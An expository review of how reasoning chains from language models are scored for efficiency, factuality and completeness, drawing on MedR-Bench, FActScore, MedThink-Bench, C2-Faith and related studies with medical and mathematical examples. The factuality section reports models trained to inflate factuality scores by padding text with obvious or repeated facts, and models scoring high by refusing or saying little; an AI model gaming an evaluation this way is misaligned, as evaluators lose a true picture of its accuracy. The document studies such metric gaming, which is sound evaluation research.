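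It is better to ask in advance whether the check could fail. In a longer version of the f(0) chain, the model put its answer back into the equations for x = 2 and x = −1 and found no contradiction. Those equations contain f(3), f(4) and other values that the model never determined, so any value of f(0) would have passed, and the check was a waste by any standard. Solving the problem again by a different method would have been a real test, but also off-path, because the answer already followed from the first solution. A reader who can't verify the mathematics might still want the second solution as a reason to trust the first.

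A step that rules out a diagnosis is harder to classify. In the MedR-Bench case of the vulval leiomyoma, the diagnosis follows from the biopsy report alone, so a step that excludes a lipoma would be off-path under the rule of minimal support. Without the biopsy, the same step could be part of the only available argument. Liu and colleagues tested mathematics and questions about Wikipedia articles, so applying their rule to medicine is an extrapolation. But the rule would still conflict with completeness here, because excluding a lipoma is one of the case's six reference steps, and a model that omits it to be efficient should lose a sixth of its completeness score.

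MedR-Bench's own efficiency score gives more credit to steps that rule out a condition, since narrowing down the possibilities brings the diagnosis closer. That seems the better rule for medicine. These steps may no longer be needed for the diagnosis once the biopsy result is available, but a doctor who takes over the patient needs to know which conditions were ruled out and why.

A dead end that was reasonable to try is waste only in hindsight. Steps 3 and 4 of the f(0) chain are examples, because substituting simple numbers into such an equation is sensible and there was no way to tell in advance which ones would help. Guan and colleagues calculated how much a perfect stopping rule would save. A rule that chose the best stopping point in every chain would match the accuracy of full thinking with only 14.2% of the tokens, while one that set a single limit per question for all chains would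 need 35.0%. Both rules require knowing the correct answer, because they use the measured accuracy at each point. The three practical methods they tested, one of which chose between full thinking and none, all did worse than the perfect rule of the same kind.

Much of the measured waste therefore arises because the model doesn't know the answer in advance, and it would be unfair to hold a model to the 14.2%. It is fairer to judge a dead end by whether the attempt was likely enough to succeed and whether the model gave up soon enough. None of the four measures assesses this directly, although a judge who sees only the earlier steps comes closest. The location of a dead end also matters, because it is part of the search in a thinking text but mostly hinders the reader in an answer text.

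The model's needs and the reader's differ most over restatements. MedR-Bench counts restatements as repetition, even when a short summary makes a long argument easier to follow. Zhai and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o-mini as an outside reader that had to work out the answer from the same truncated chains. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on MATH-500, redundancy was 91% when the model had to answer but only 31% for the outside reader, which often needed text that the model could do without. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-R1, at 69% and 58%. GPT-4o-mini may also be weaker at mathematics than the models whose chains it read, which would widen the gap for reasons unrelated to clarity.

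Repetition is also a poor sign that the reasoning is over. Zhai and colleagues tried stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number. This cut the text by 68% but lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often restates an intermediate result just before the last calculation. A repeated number therefore doesn't always mark the start of wasted steps, although the experiment doesn't prove that the restatement helped the model calculate. Kaiser and colleagues detect repetition by compressing the thinking text with an ordinary file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive text the most. Useful summaries and text from a model stuck in a loop both compress well, so someone still has to read the text to tell them apart.

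## Factuality and what it leaves out

An efficient chain can still be wrong. Factuality is the share of effective steps that are true, a precision-type score that should reveal such errors. However, it can miss bad reasoning when the step itself is true.

### Truth, validity and support in the record

Suppose the record of the tired patient with Hashimoto's disease gives her symptoms and blood tests but not her pulse. A chain about her could fail in four ways:

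- It states that Hashimoto's disease is an infection. This is false, so it is a failure of factuality.
- It argues that an underactive thyroid causes tiredness, that she is tired, and that her thyroid is therefore underactive. Both premises are true, and so is the conclusion, but anemia would make her tired too. This is a failure of validity.
- It states that her pulse is slow. An underactive thyroid often slows the pulse, but nobody recorded hers. The chain turns a general truth into a finding about this patient, without support in the record.
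- It cites her hormone level and antibodies, but the model chose the diagnosis only because a referral letter suggested it. Every step may be true and valid, but the chain is unfaithful.

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, keep most of these apart. They score validity separately. Because clinical reasoning often deals in probabilities, they don't require strict logical proof, only that an inference be defensible on the evidence available at that point. They combine truth and support in the record into one score, but raters have to distinguish documented findings, inferences and general knowledge. A plausible finding counts as unsupported if the record doesn't contain it. They don't score faithfulness, because raters see only the text.

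In MedR-Bench, the judge model gives each step a single verdict, so a low factuality score can reflect a false medical claim, an invented finding or a bad inference. DeepSeek-R1 lost a point in the Traboulsi case for a step that was closer to an invalid inference than to a false fact. The judge's prompt is mostly about medical knowledge, though, so the judge may also accept an invalid step if its facts are right.

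### FActScore and its successors

One verdict per step is awkward when a step contains several claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) instead divides texts into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information. In biographies by ChatGPT, the average sentence contained 4.4 of these facts, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A text's FActScore is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source supports.

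Human annotators checked the models' biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator and lower the score, whereas MedR-Bench removes ineffective steps before checking the rest. Excluding irrelevant facts would have raised ChatGPT's score by about 6 points, to 64.5%, and PerplexityAI's by about 14 points, to 85.4%.

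FActScore rests on three assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts are equally important, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but clinical reasoning often doesn't.

Later methods changed how the claims are chosen. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes two of them. SAFE (2024) extended the approach beyond biographies. It rewrites claims that contain vague references and drops irrelevant ones. According to the VeriScore paper (2024), this filter also removed many claims worth checking. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret them.

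Judging each fact separately can also miss errors in how the facts are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph that mixes up two men named Dick Hanley, one from American football and the other a swimmer. Each fact is true of one of them, so the FActScore is 100%, even though no real person fits the whole description.

FActScore is still used, often alongside other measures. *It's All Training* (2026) reports it with the average number of facts per response, and applies it only to the model's answer, not its reasoning.

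### Three effects of using a proportion

Adding obviously true steps to a chain of reasoning raises its factuality score without removing any errors. Two false steps out of 10 give a factuality of 80%, and two out of 40 give 95%. A reader of the longer chain has to find the same number of errors among four times as many steps.

In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that models can raise their factuality scores by stating the obvious or repeating easy facts. They trained a small Mistral model to fill biographies with obvious statements, and its FActScore rose from 54.0% to 83.0%. Training it to repeat easy facts instead raised the score to 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, reached 82.2% with obvious statements. Medical answers, scored with SAFE, had less room to improve. Repetition raised their score from 83.4% to 87.3%, and obvious statements made almost no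 difference.

Their correction counts only claims that are informative and distinct. Let H be a list of statements that are true of almost any subject in the domain, such as "this person exists". The weight of a claim c is then:

- Weight = −log P(c | H)

A claim that is certain given H has a weight of zero. The method selects claims so that none implies another and their total weight is as high as possible, then fact-checks only those. This lowered the score of the obvious biographies from 83.0% to 36.2%, but that of ordinary biographies only from 54.0% to 49.6%.

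In MedR-Bench, a model can't raise its factuality score by repeating itself, but it can by stating an obvious truth relevant to the case, such as that a high hormone level needs an explanation.

A cautious model can also score high by saying little. "Further tests may be useful" is almost impossible to refute. FActScore leaves refusals out of the calculation, and Min and colleagues presume that ChatGPT's score improved because it declined to write 14% of the biographies. They also show a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts with every score. In the three-score scheme, a low completeness score should reveal this kind of caution.

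Finally, the factuality score gives all errors the same weight. A chain with 20 effective steps, one of them false, scores 95% whether the error is a drug's approval year or a tenfold overdose. Under the rubric by Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, a single false statement that could directly harm the patient lowers the accuracy score to 1 out of 5, and raters flag safety-critical errors separately. This suits medicine better than averaging, because the correct steps don't reduce the harm an overdose could do. However, the rubric is a proposal, and nobody has tested whether raters would apply it consistently.

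### Checking claims against sources

Most of these methods check a claim by retrieval. A search system finds passages that seem relevant, and a language model called the verifier decides whether they support the claim. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, tested this on MedExpert, a set of 540 medical questions and model-written answers about mental health and prenatal care. Clinicians had already marked the errors in the answers.

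Even the clinicians' labels were uncertain. They had originally flagged 225 sentences as false, but when five clinicians reviewed these, they kept only 86 as factual errors, withdrew 63, reclassified 37 as omissions and treated 39 as general comments. The reviewers saw the verdicts of six verifier models during the review, which may have influenced them. They also changed the severity rating of 38 of the 86 errors they kept, so weighting errors by severity would introduce further disagreements.

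For each claim, the search system retrieved ten passages from a collection of 30.3 million, taken from medical papers, textbooks and a clinical reference work. The verifier chose one of four labels: supported, refuted, no evidence or ambiguous. With the best search system, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 22 of the 86 errors, or 25.6%, and raised 17 false alarms. When "no evidence" and "ambiguous" also counted as errors, the model found 48 but raised 54 false alarms. Flagging the same number of sentences at random would have found about 39. The test was hard because a clinician had doubted each of the 225 sentences at some point.

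GPT-5.4 found no more errors when it used eight times as many reasoning tokens, and it found only 15 when a live Google search replaced the fixed collection. The same system did much better on SciFact, a set of claims based on scientific papers, where it found 81% of the refuted claims. About 90% of the papers with the relevant evidence were in the collection, whereas nobody knows whether suitable evidence exists for every claim in an open-ended answer.

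To find where the process failed, Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label 200 passages from each of four search systems and 281 explanations from each of six verifiers. A passage or explanation could have several faults.

| Failure | Lowest to highest rate |
|---|---|
| **Passages** | |
| Too broad or too narrow for the claim | 56.0–71.5% |
| On topic, but neither confirms nor contradicts the claim | 41.0–55.0% |
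| Irrelevant | 14.0–35.0% |
| **Verifiers' explanations** | |
| Ignores relevant passages | 3.2–20.6% |
| Misreads a passage | 1.4–16.0% |
| Goes beyond the evidence, for instance by reading a lack of contradiction as a refutation | 6.4–22.1% |
| Fails to reconcile conflicting passages | 2.5–10.3% |
| Sounds more certain than the evidence allows | 2.8–15.3% |

The rates for passages are more reliable than those for explanations. Claude's labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.86 for passages but only 0.57 for explanations.

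Poor evidence seems to be a larger problem for the best verifier than poor reasoning. Only 14.5% of the passages from the best search system met every quality standard. GPT-5.4's explanations were sound 89% of the time, yet it missed three quarters of the errors. A verifier can reason correctly from poor passages and still accept a false claim.

One example is the claim that dizziness on standing is "also known as orthostatic hypotension". That term refers to a drop in blood pressure, which may or may not cause dizziness. GPT-5.4 correctly refuted the claim when given passages from the medical collection, but accepted it when given Google results, partly because a page from UCLA Health used the two terms interchangeably.

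A passage may also be correct but hard to compare with the claim. If a chain recommends 400 mg of ibuprofen for an adult and the passage gives 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, the verifier has to assume a weight, because the dose fits that range only for someone who weighs between 40 and 80 kg.

An unconfirmed claim is easy to mistake for a refuted one, especially if the verifier has only two labels. FActScore's "not supported" label covers both. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted only 13 of them. Others were absent from the article, such as the statement that a South Korean actor had donated to charity, which may well be true. Likewise, a drug's rare side effect can be real even if a short list of common ones omits it.

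When guidelines conflict, there may be no single correct verdict. Countries start routine breast screening at different ages, so the same recommendation can be right under one guideline and wrong under another. The "ambiguous" label allows for such conflicts. The judge in MedR-Bench has no such label, so its verdict may depend on which pages the search engine ranks highest.

These failures also affect how to read MedR-Bench's high factuality scores. If its judge caught only 25.6% of false steps and never marked a true step as false, a measured factuality of 94% would mean a true value of about 77%. This figure illustrates how large the error could be. It is not an estimate, because the tasks differ and human reviewers rarely disagreed with MedR-Bench's judge, although the judge's verdicts may have influenced the reviewers.

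### Whether longer chains contain more falsehoods

A long chain can be as factual as a short one. Each additional claim is another chance to be wrong, but factuality depends on the share of claims that are wrong rather than the number.

Suppose each effective step has a probability p of being false. A chain with E effective steps contains pE false ones on average. If p is 5%, a chain with 10 effective steps has an average of 0.5 errors and one with 40 has 2, but the expected factuality of both is 95%. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^E, which is 40% for 10 steps and 87% for 40. A doctor who needs an error-free chain therefore has a reason to prefer the shorter one, even though their expected factuality is the same.

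Factuality falls with length only if the added steps are more likely to be false than the earlier ones. This happened in the biographies, where all three models were less accurate toward the end. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because models tend to begin with facts that are common in their training data, such as a person's nationality and profession, and because early errors lead to later ones.

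Errors can spread through clinical reasoning too. A model that misreads a hormone level in its second step may base the next six steps on that mistake. But additional steps can also include a check that finds the error and makes the rest of the chain more accurate. The false step would still lower the factuality score.

One model can make more errors than another without having a higher error rate. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two open models of the same size, both had a FActScore of about 40%, but Alpaca wrote 17 facts per biography and Vicuna 46, so roughly 10 facts were unsupported in Alpaca's biographies and 27 in Vicuna's. Since these are different models, the comparison can't show what happens when one model writes more. The MedR-Bench results are mixed on whether verbose models are less factual. Qwen-QwQ, which Qiu and colleagues describe as verbose, had the lowest factuality in diagnosis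 when it received all the test results, but not when it had to request them.

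## Completeness and the reference it depends on

A chain of thought can contain no false statements and still leave out something important. Completeness, the share of reference steps that appear in the chain, is meant to detect such omissions. It can only detect missing steps that are in the reference, so a chain that scores perfectly against one reference can score poorly against another.

Finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 shows how much completeness can depend on the reference. Claude used repeated division, and its solution could serve as a reference with four steps: three divisions and the answer, 21. Another model might factor both numbers instead. Since 1071 = 3 × 3 × 7 × 17 and 462 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11, they share the factors 3 and 7, and the answer is again 21. This solution is just as good, but it contains only one of the four reference steps, the answer, so its completeness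 is 25%. If the reference used factoring, the second solution would score 100% and Claude's would score 25%.

### Where reference steps come from

MedR-Bench takes its reference steps from the discussion sections of case reports. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025), another medical benchmark, also scores models against case reports and calls the score "reasoning recall". The reports in PubMed Central have the advantage of coming from many countries, whereas the case conferences in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reflect the practice of one hospital in Boston.

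Clinicians write case reports after they know how the case ended. They can explain why each rejected diagnosis was wrong, but have little reason to record how plausible it looked on the first day. They also choose what to discuss, and usually focus on whatever made the case worth publishing and leave out routine work. A model that sensibly considers a common disease first may therefore get no credit for it.

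For MedThink-Bench, experts wrote the steps specifically for grading. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, selected 500 difficult questions from ten public datasets, on subjects from pathology to public health. Two physicians independently wrote the reasoning for each question, and a third settled any disagreement. People who write steps for grading have less reason to skip the routine ones, but hindsight may still influence them because the questions came with correct answers. Writing the steps is also slow, which Zhou and colleagues give as the reason the benchmark is small.

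Outside medicine, a reference is often a short list of key steps. *MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides such lists for 837 questions about images, covering mathematics, science, logic and everyday scenes. It defines key steps as those a solver must take to reach the correct answer. GPT-4o drafted solutions after being given the correct answers, and human annotators then extracted the steps, or wrote their own solution if the draft was poor. The lists contain 3,865 steps in total, an average of fewer than five per question.

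A step that one method requires may be unnecessary in another. For example, Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor by repeated division, but none of those divisions is needed if the solver factors the numbers instead. *MME-CoT* therefore required its annotators to supply every method for problems that have more than one.

### Four chains that are hard to score

**A sound route that the reference doesn't take.** If a problem has several references, a grader can score the chain against each one and keep the best result. Let Mₖ be the number of steps in reference k and Cₖ the number of these that the chain covers. Then:

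- Completeness = the highest value of Cₖ / Mₖ over all references

This gives both solutions of the divisor problem 100%. Pooling the two references into one list would not work, because each solution would cover only four of the list's seven different steps, or 57%.

*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) uses the same rule for StepSTEM, a set of 283 graduate-level problems in science and engineering. One problem asks for the angular momentum of two rotating masses. The first reference calculates each mass's contribution separately, and the second uses the inertia tensor, which describes how the mass is distributed. Two models reached the correct answer by different methods, and the rule matched each solution to the reference that used the same method. When a problem has several references, the same chain could score very differently depending on which reference the grader used.

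The rule helps only if the references include the route the model takes. Of the 283 problems, 211 have a single reference. Only one of the 30 mathematics problems has more than one reference, although such problems can often be solved in several ways, so some valid routes are probably missing.

Other benchmarks are less flexible. *Seeing is Not Reasoning* (2025), which tests reasoning about physical experiments, allows the key steps in any logical order but requires each valid chain to contain all of them. Flexible ordering would not help the model that factors. *THINK-Bench* (2025) bases both recall and precision on matches with the reference, so an unlisted route can lower both. *MME-CoT* counts a step outside the reference toward precision if it is logically correct, so a correct but unlisted route lowers only recall.

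A judge model can also be told to look beyond the reference. *DRT* (2026), a method for reasoning about images, prompts its judge to accept reference steps that the model has merged, split or reworded. The judge also counts sound steps outside the reference separately, such as those that eliminate alternatives. This separate count records good reasoning but doesn't raise the number of matched steps. The factoring solution should get full credit, and for that the grader needs either a second reference or permission to accept an equivalent argument.

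A reference can omit a step because experts consider it obvious. Doctors ask about penicillin allergy before they prescribe amoxicillin, but few would mention it in an article. If the reference for a case of pneumonia leaves this step out, a chain can score 100% for completeness without considering allergies, and one that does consider them gains nothing. Someone should add the step before grading begins, but a second expert may not notice that it is missing because they take it for granted too.

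The reference may also spell out something trivial, and a reasoning chain that omits it then loses as much of its completeness score as one that omits a decisive test result.

A chain of reasoning can include a reference step and later contradict it. In the invented case of Hashimoto's disease, one reference step is that antibodies against the thyroid point to an autoimmune cause. A chain might include this step but then discount the finding entirely because healthy people can have these antibodies too. MedR-Bench's prompt would still count the step as covered, but it should not, since the chain ends up contradicting the reference.

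A stricter prompt doesn't fully solve this. The judge in MedThink-Bench assesses whether the chain adequately supports each expert step, but Zhou and colleagues found a case in which it credited a tentative line of reasoning that the model later abandoned.

Rejecting a diagnosis is different from retracting a step. If the reference rules out anemia, a chain that raises anemia and then rules it out for a good reason has covered that step. A judge therefore has to compare the reference with the chain's final position, not just search for matching phrases.

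A long list of diagnoses can include the right answer by chance. Tiredness has dozens of causes, and a model that picked 20 out of 50 at random would include the correct one 40% of the time. Under MedR-Bench's lenient matching, the judge might give credit for such a list. It should do so only if the chain explains why the evidence favors the correct diagnosis over the others.

References are harder to match with a list of names when they are written to connect findings to conclusions. For example, a list could easily match "Hashimoto's disease", but not "antibodies against the thyroid point to an autoimmune cause".

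### Why an omission can matter more than an error

A reader can check only the reasoning that a chain states. If the chain says that a tumor is benign because of the biopsy, a doctor can look at the biopsy report. If it gives only the diagnosis, the doctor has to redo the reasoning or trust the model.

An omission can also be dangerous when the diagnosis is right. Suppose a man has chest pain when he climbs stairs, and his record shows that he takes sildenafil. A chain correctly diagnoses angina and includes the fact that nitrates relieve it, but omits the fact that nitrates combined with sildenafil can cause a severe drop in blood pressure. Accuracy, efficiency and factuality could all be 100%, but completeness would be lower if the reference includes the interaction.

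Completeness gives every reference step equal weight, which is a poor fit for medicine, where one missing step can kill the patient. If the reference has ten steps, a chain that omits only a critical one scores 90%, the same as a chain that omits only the patient's age.

### Does completeness reward imitation?

The main objection to the completeness score is that it measures how closely a model resembles whoever wrote the reference. A case report is written after the fact and covers the points one team found interesting. Two equally good doctors might cover different parts of it, and a model that has learned how case reports are usually written might score higher than both.

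In *MedCaseReasoning*, training open models on reasoning from case reports raised both their reasoning recall and their diagnostic accuracy. The rise in recall could be pure imitation, but a change of style alone would be unlikely to improve accuracy, so at least part of what the models learned was useful. The results don't show how much of the rise in recall came from better reasoning.

There are two main replies to the objection. One is to give credit for equivalent routes, and the other is to give more weight to the steps that matter most. The rubric for expressed clinical reasoning by Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo does both. For each case, the reference has critical components, such as a decisive finding, a contraindication or a diagnosis too dangerous to miss, and supporting steps that make the reasoning explicit. Raters then score completeness from 1 to 5:

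| Score | What the response covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Several critical components are missing |
| 2 | One critical component is missing, which weakens or changes the conclusion |
| 3 | All critical components are present, but one or more supporting steps are missing |
| 4 | All critical components and most supporting steps are present, with only minor omissions |
| 5 | All required components or defensible equivalents are present and adequately connected to the conclusion |

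The chain that overlooked the sildenafil would score 2, however many other steps it covered. A weighted proportion would penalize the omission less. Suppose the last three of the five reference steps in the Hashimoto case are critical and count three times as much as the first two, for a total weight of 11. The short chain, which covered steps 1, 4 and 5, scores 7/11, or 64%, and the long chain, which also covered step 2, scores 8/11, or 73%. The gap between them is 9 points, compared with 20 without weights. Under the rubric, both chains would score 2 because they miss the critical third step.

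For medical use, the rubric's approach seems better than either proportion, since no number of supporting steps can make up for a missing critical one. But the rubric can't distinguish two chains that miss the same critical step and differ in everything else. The boundary between scores 3 and 4 is also unclear, because a response that lacks one supporting step fits both descriptions.

Several other rules in the rubric affect the hard cases. Raters judge a list of possible diagnoses by the evidence available at that point in the case, so a sensible first guess doesn't lose marks because a later test refuted it. A list that includes a relevant diagnosis but badly misplaces it scores only 2, and top marks require a list of appropriate breadth. For emergencies, raters give no credit for merely naming several possible courses of action. Case writers must also specify the mandatory safety steps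 and acceptable alternatives before they see any response, which gives them a chance to write down the obvious ones.

The completeness score still depends on who decides which steps are critical, and experts may disagree. The clinicians in the MedExpert review often changed the original ratings of error severity, and judging omissions may be no easier. Several experts could write references separately, and the steps they all list could count as critical, but this would miss any step they all consider too obvious to mention.

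The rubric is also untested for agreement between raters. One of its sources, a tool for assessing the reasoning of medical trainees, achieved only fair to good agreement among trained examiners. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo state that nobody has yet measured whether the rubric captures good reasoning or is useful in practice, and they recommend a pilot with 10 to 20 cases before any large study.

### Whether judge models notice what is missing

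A judge model might avoid the problems with references by deciding for itself what a complete argument requires. MedThink-Bench tested this by having GPT-4o-mini grade reasoning chains from twelve models with and without a reference. With the reference, GPT-4o-mini saw the question, the whole chain and one expert step at a time, and decided whether the chain supported that step. Without it, GPT-4o-mini first estimated how many steps the question required and then counted how many of them the chain covered. Medical experts graded the same chains.

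| | Experts | Judge with reference | Judge without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest average score of any model | 45–76% | 48–77% | 82–91% |
| Correlation with expert scores, by model | – | 0.68–0.87 | 0.01–0.27 |
| Agreement with experts on the ranking of models (Kendall's tau) | – | 0.88 | 0.06 |

Twelve models make 66 pairs. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.88 means the judge and the experts ordered about 62 of them the same way. A tau of 0.06 is barely better than chance. Grading all the questions took GPT-4o-mini 52 minutes and cost less than a dollar, while the experts needed about 62 hours.

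The judge was less reliable on single steps than on averages. Experts accepted about 85% of the steps it credited, and it credited about 84% of the steps they accepted. Because the two kinds of error were about equally common, they largely cancelled out in the averages. Having a reference did not make weak judges reliable. When ten models scored the same set of chains from Llama-3.3-70B, the larger judges gave averages of about 52% to 55%, while three small Llama models gave 70% to 89%.

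Zhou and colleagues describe the experts' task in two ways, and what the high correlation implies about the references depends on which description is accurate. In one passage, the experts decided for themselves which steps each question required. In another, they checked whether the steps already in the reference were present. If they used their own lists, the correlation suggests that the written references come close to what experts generally expect. If they used the reference, it shows only that the judge can match steps, which does not answer the objection about imitation.

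Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested whether judges without a reference notice missing steps. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had marked every step as correct and useful, and deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle part of each. The median solution had 13 steps, eight of them in the middle part, so the 70% deletion removed six. Three judge models scored the remaining text for completeness from 0 to 4. For comparison, GPT-4.1 also scored it with access to the original solution and a list of the deleted steps.

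| Middle steps deleted | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 with the deleted steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| 30% | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.17 |

The judges lowered their scores as more steps were deleted, but not by enough. Even with 70% of the middle steps removed, they gave more than half of the solutions at least 3 out of 4. Their scores also did not reliably separate solutions with worse gaps from the rest. Within each level of deletion, the rank correlation between the judges' scores and the comparison scores never exceeded 0.33, and for DeepSeek-V3.1 at 10% deletion it was about zero.

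Mittal and Arike think the judges mistake a coherent text for a complete one. A capable judge may also fill in the missing algebra itself without detecting the gap.

The same judges were better at detecting a bad step than a missing one. Mittal and Arike replaced one step with a plausible but illogical version and asked the judges whether it followed from the earlier steps. The judges detected 83% to 95% of the replacements, but also wrongly rejected 10% to 30% of the original steps. When given the whole solution, they identified the exact position of the bad step only 56% to 68% of the time.

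The size of the leniency is uncertain because the comparison scores came from GPT-4.1 rather than people, each task used only one prompt, and a five-point scale captures small gaps poorly. The test also covered only mathematics, where readers routinely skip steps they can reconstruct. But the judge without a reference was also too generous in MedThink-Bench, where human experts were the standard. An imperfect reference therefore seems better than none, at least for the judge models in these two studies, because it specifies what the judge should look for.

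## What longer reasoning gains and loses on each score

The best evidence on the effects of length comes from benchmarks with reference steps, because judge models often overlook gaps when they have no reference. MedR-Bench includes one unusually verbose model, Qwen-QwQ, an experimental 32-billion-parameter open model from November 2024. When QwQ received all of a patient's test results, its efficiency was 71%, while the other four models reached 93% to 97%. It also had the lowest factuality, at 84%, but the second-highest completeness, at 80%. Qiu and colleagues see this as a trade-off in which exhaustive writing wastes steps but covers more of the reference reasoning. They suspect that QwQ makes too many attempts because it was trained to reflect deeply.

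The full results are percentages, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. For DeepSeek-R1 they refer to the answer text.

| | Efficiency | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis, all test results (oracle)** | | | |
| QwQ | 71.2 (69.5–72.9) | 84.0 (82.2–85.8) | 80.0 (78.1–81.8) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.2 (96.7–97.7) | 95.0 (94.3–95.7) | 78.3 (77.2–79.4) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 95.9 (95.4–96.4) | 98.2 (97.8–98.6) | 83.3 (82.2–84.4) |
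| o3-mini | 94.3 (93.6–95.1) | 94.9 (94.2–95.6) | 75.4 (74.1–76.7) |
| Baichuan-M1 | 92.8 (92.1–93.5) | 96.8 (96.4–97.3) | 75.1 (73.9–76.4) |
| **Diagnosis, one request for tests (1-turn)** | | | |
| QwQ | 77.0 (75.3–78.6) | 88.1 (86.5–89.8) | 66.9 (63.8–70.0) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.9 (95.0–96.7) | 87.2 (85.5–88.8) | 54.9 (52.8–57.0) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 83.8 (82.6–85.0) | 87.2 (85.5–88.8) | 54.5 (52.2–56.7) |
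| o3-mini | 91.6 (90.4–92.8) | 83.2 (81.3–85.0) | 50.9 (48.6–53.1) |
| Baichuan-M1 | 82.9 (81.3–84.5) | 88.6 (87.2–90.0) | 53.4 (51.2–55.7) |
| **Treatment planning** | | | |
| QwQ | 84.8 (83.4–86.1) | 94.4 (93.4–95.4) | 77.7 (75.4–80.0) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.3 (94.4–96.1) | 94.6 (93.6–95.6) | 68.1 (66.0–70.2) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 93.7 (92.8–94.5) | 97.0 (96.3–97.6) | 75.9 (73.8–78.0) |
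| o3-mini | 94.7 (93.9–95.4) | 96.8 (96.1–97.5) | 70.6 (68.6–72.7) |
| Baichuan-M1 | 88.5 (87.4–89.6) | 96.6 (95.8–97.3) | 70.2 (68.0–72.3) |

### How much QwQ gets for its extra steps

In the oracle setting, QwQ's completeness is only 1.7 points above DeepSeek-R1's, with overlapping intervals, while its efficiency is 26 points lower. Gemini covers more of the reference than QwQ does, and 96% of its steps are effective, so a model can achieve high completeness without being nearly as inefficient as QwQ. In treatment planning, QwQ has the highest completeness, but its interval overlaps with Gemini's.

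QwQ has a clear lead only in the 1-turn setting, where it is 12 points ahead, but its average there must cover fewer than the full 957 cases. The interval extends 3.1 points on either side of the average, whereas 957 cases would give at most 3.0 points, even if every case scored either 0% or 100%, the widest possible spread. The average therefore covers at most about 880 cases, and only about 500 if QwQ's scores varied as much as o3-mini's. If the missing cases were hard ones on which QwQ produced no usable reasoning, leaving them out would have raised its average. QwQ's treatment results also seem to be incomplete, since the interval for its accuracy fits 450 cases, not 496.

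The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 is also uneven. QwQ doesn't separate its thinking from its answer, so the judge scored its search and its explanation as one text, whereas DeepSeek-R1's main scores cover only the explanation. A fairer comparison is with DeepSeek-R1's thinking text. In the oracle setting, that text scored 90% for efficiency, 96% for factuality and 91% for completeness. It beat QwQ on all three scores there and in treatment planning. In the 1-turn setting, QwQ was ahead only on factuality.

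QwQ's low factuality is mostly confined to the oracle setting. Its factuality in the 1-turn setting is 88%, the second-highest score, and in treatment planning it matches DeepSeek-R1's. Complete test results raised the factuality of the other four models by 8 to 12 points but lowered QwQ's by 4. If verbosity alone produced false statements, QwQ should have scored poorly in both settings. Its efficiency also fell with more information, while the other models' efficiency rose. Perhaps a longer record gives QwQ more to restate and speculate about, but this can't be confirmed from averages alone.

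The five models also show no consistent relationship between efficiency and completeness. The rank correlation is 0.2 in the oracle setting, −0.3 in the 1-turn setting and −0.7 in treatment planning. With only five models, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.7 in either direction nearly a quarter of the time. The models range from 14 billion to 671 billion parameters, and one of them, Baichuan-M1, had special medical training. Either difference could affect the scores more than reasoning length does.

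### One model, two texts

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between DeepSeek-R1's two texts, since the same model wrote both for the same cases.

| | Efficiency | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis, oracle** | | | |
| Answer text | 97.2 | 95.0 | 78.3 |
| Thinking text | 89.7 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| **Diagnosis, 1-turn** | | | |
| Answer text | 95.9 | 87.2 | 54.9 |
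| Thinking text | 88.2 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| **Treatment planning** | | | |
| Answer text | 95.3 | 94.6 | 68.1 |
| Thinking text | 88.9 | 95.9 | 80.5 |
| **Examination recommendation** | | | |
| Answer text | 98.6 | 96.8 | – |
| Thinking text | 89.8 | 95.4 | – |

The thinking text covers more of the reference than the answer text, scoring 12 to 13 points higher on completeness in all three settings where it was measured. Its efficiency is 6 to 9 points lower. Factuality is nearly the same, slightly higher when the model has the full record and slightly lower when some test results are missing. Qiu and colleagues give intervals only for the answer text, but for completeness these are about 1 to 2 points on either side, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 12.

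These results are much stronger evidence that longer reasoning trades efficiency for completeness than that it reduces factuality. The loss of efficiency is also fairly small. In the oracle setting, the share of missing reference steps falls from 22% to 9%, while the share of ineffective steps rises from about 3% to about 10%.

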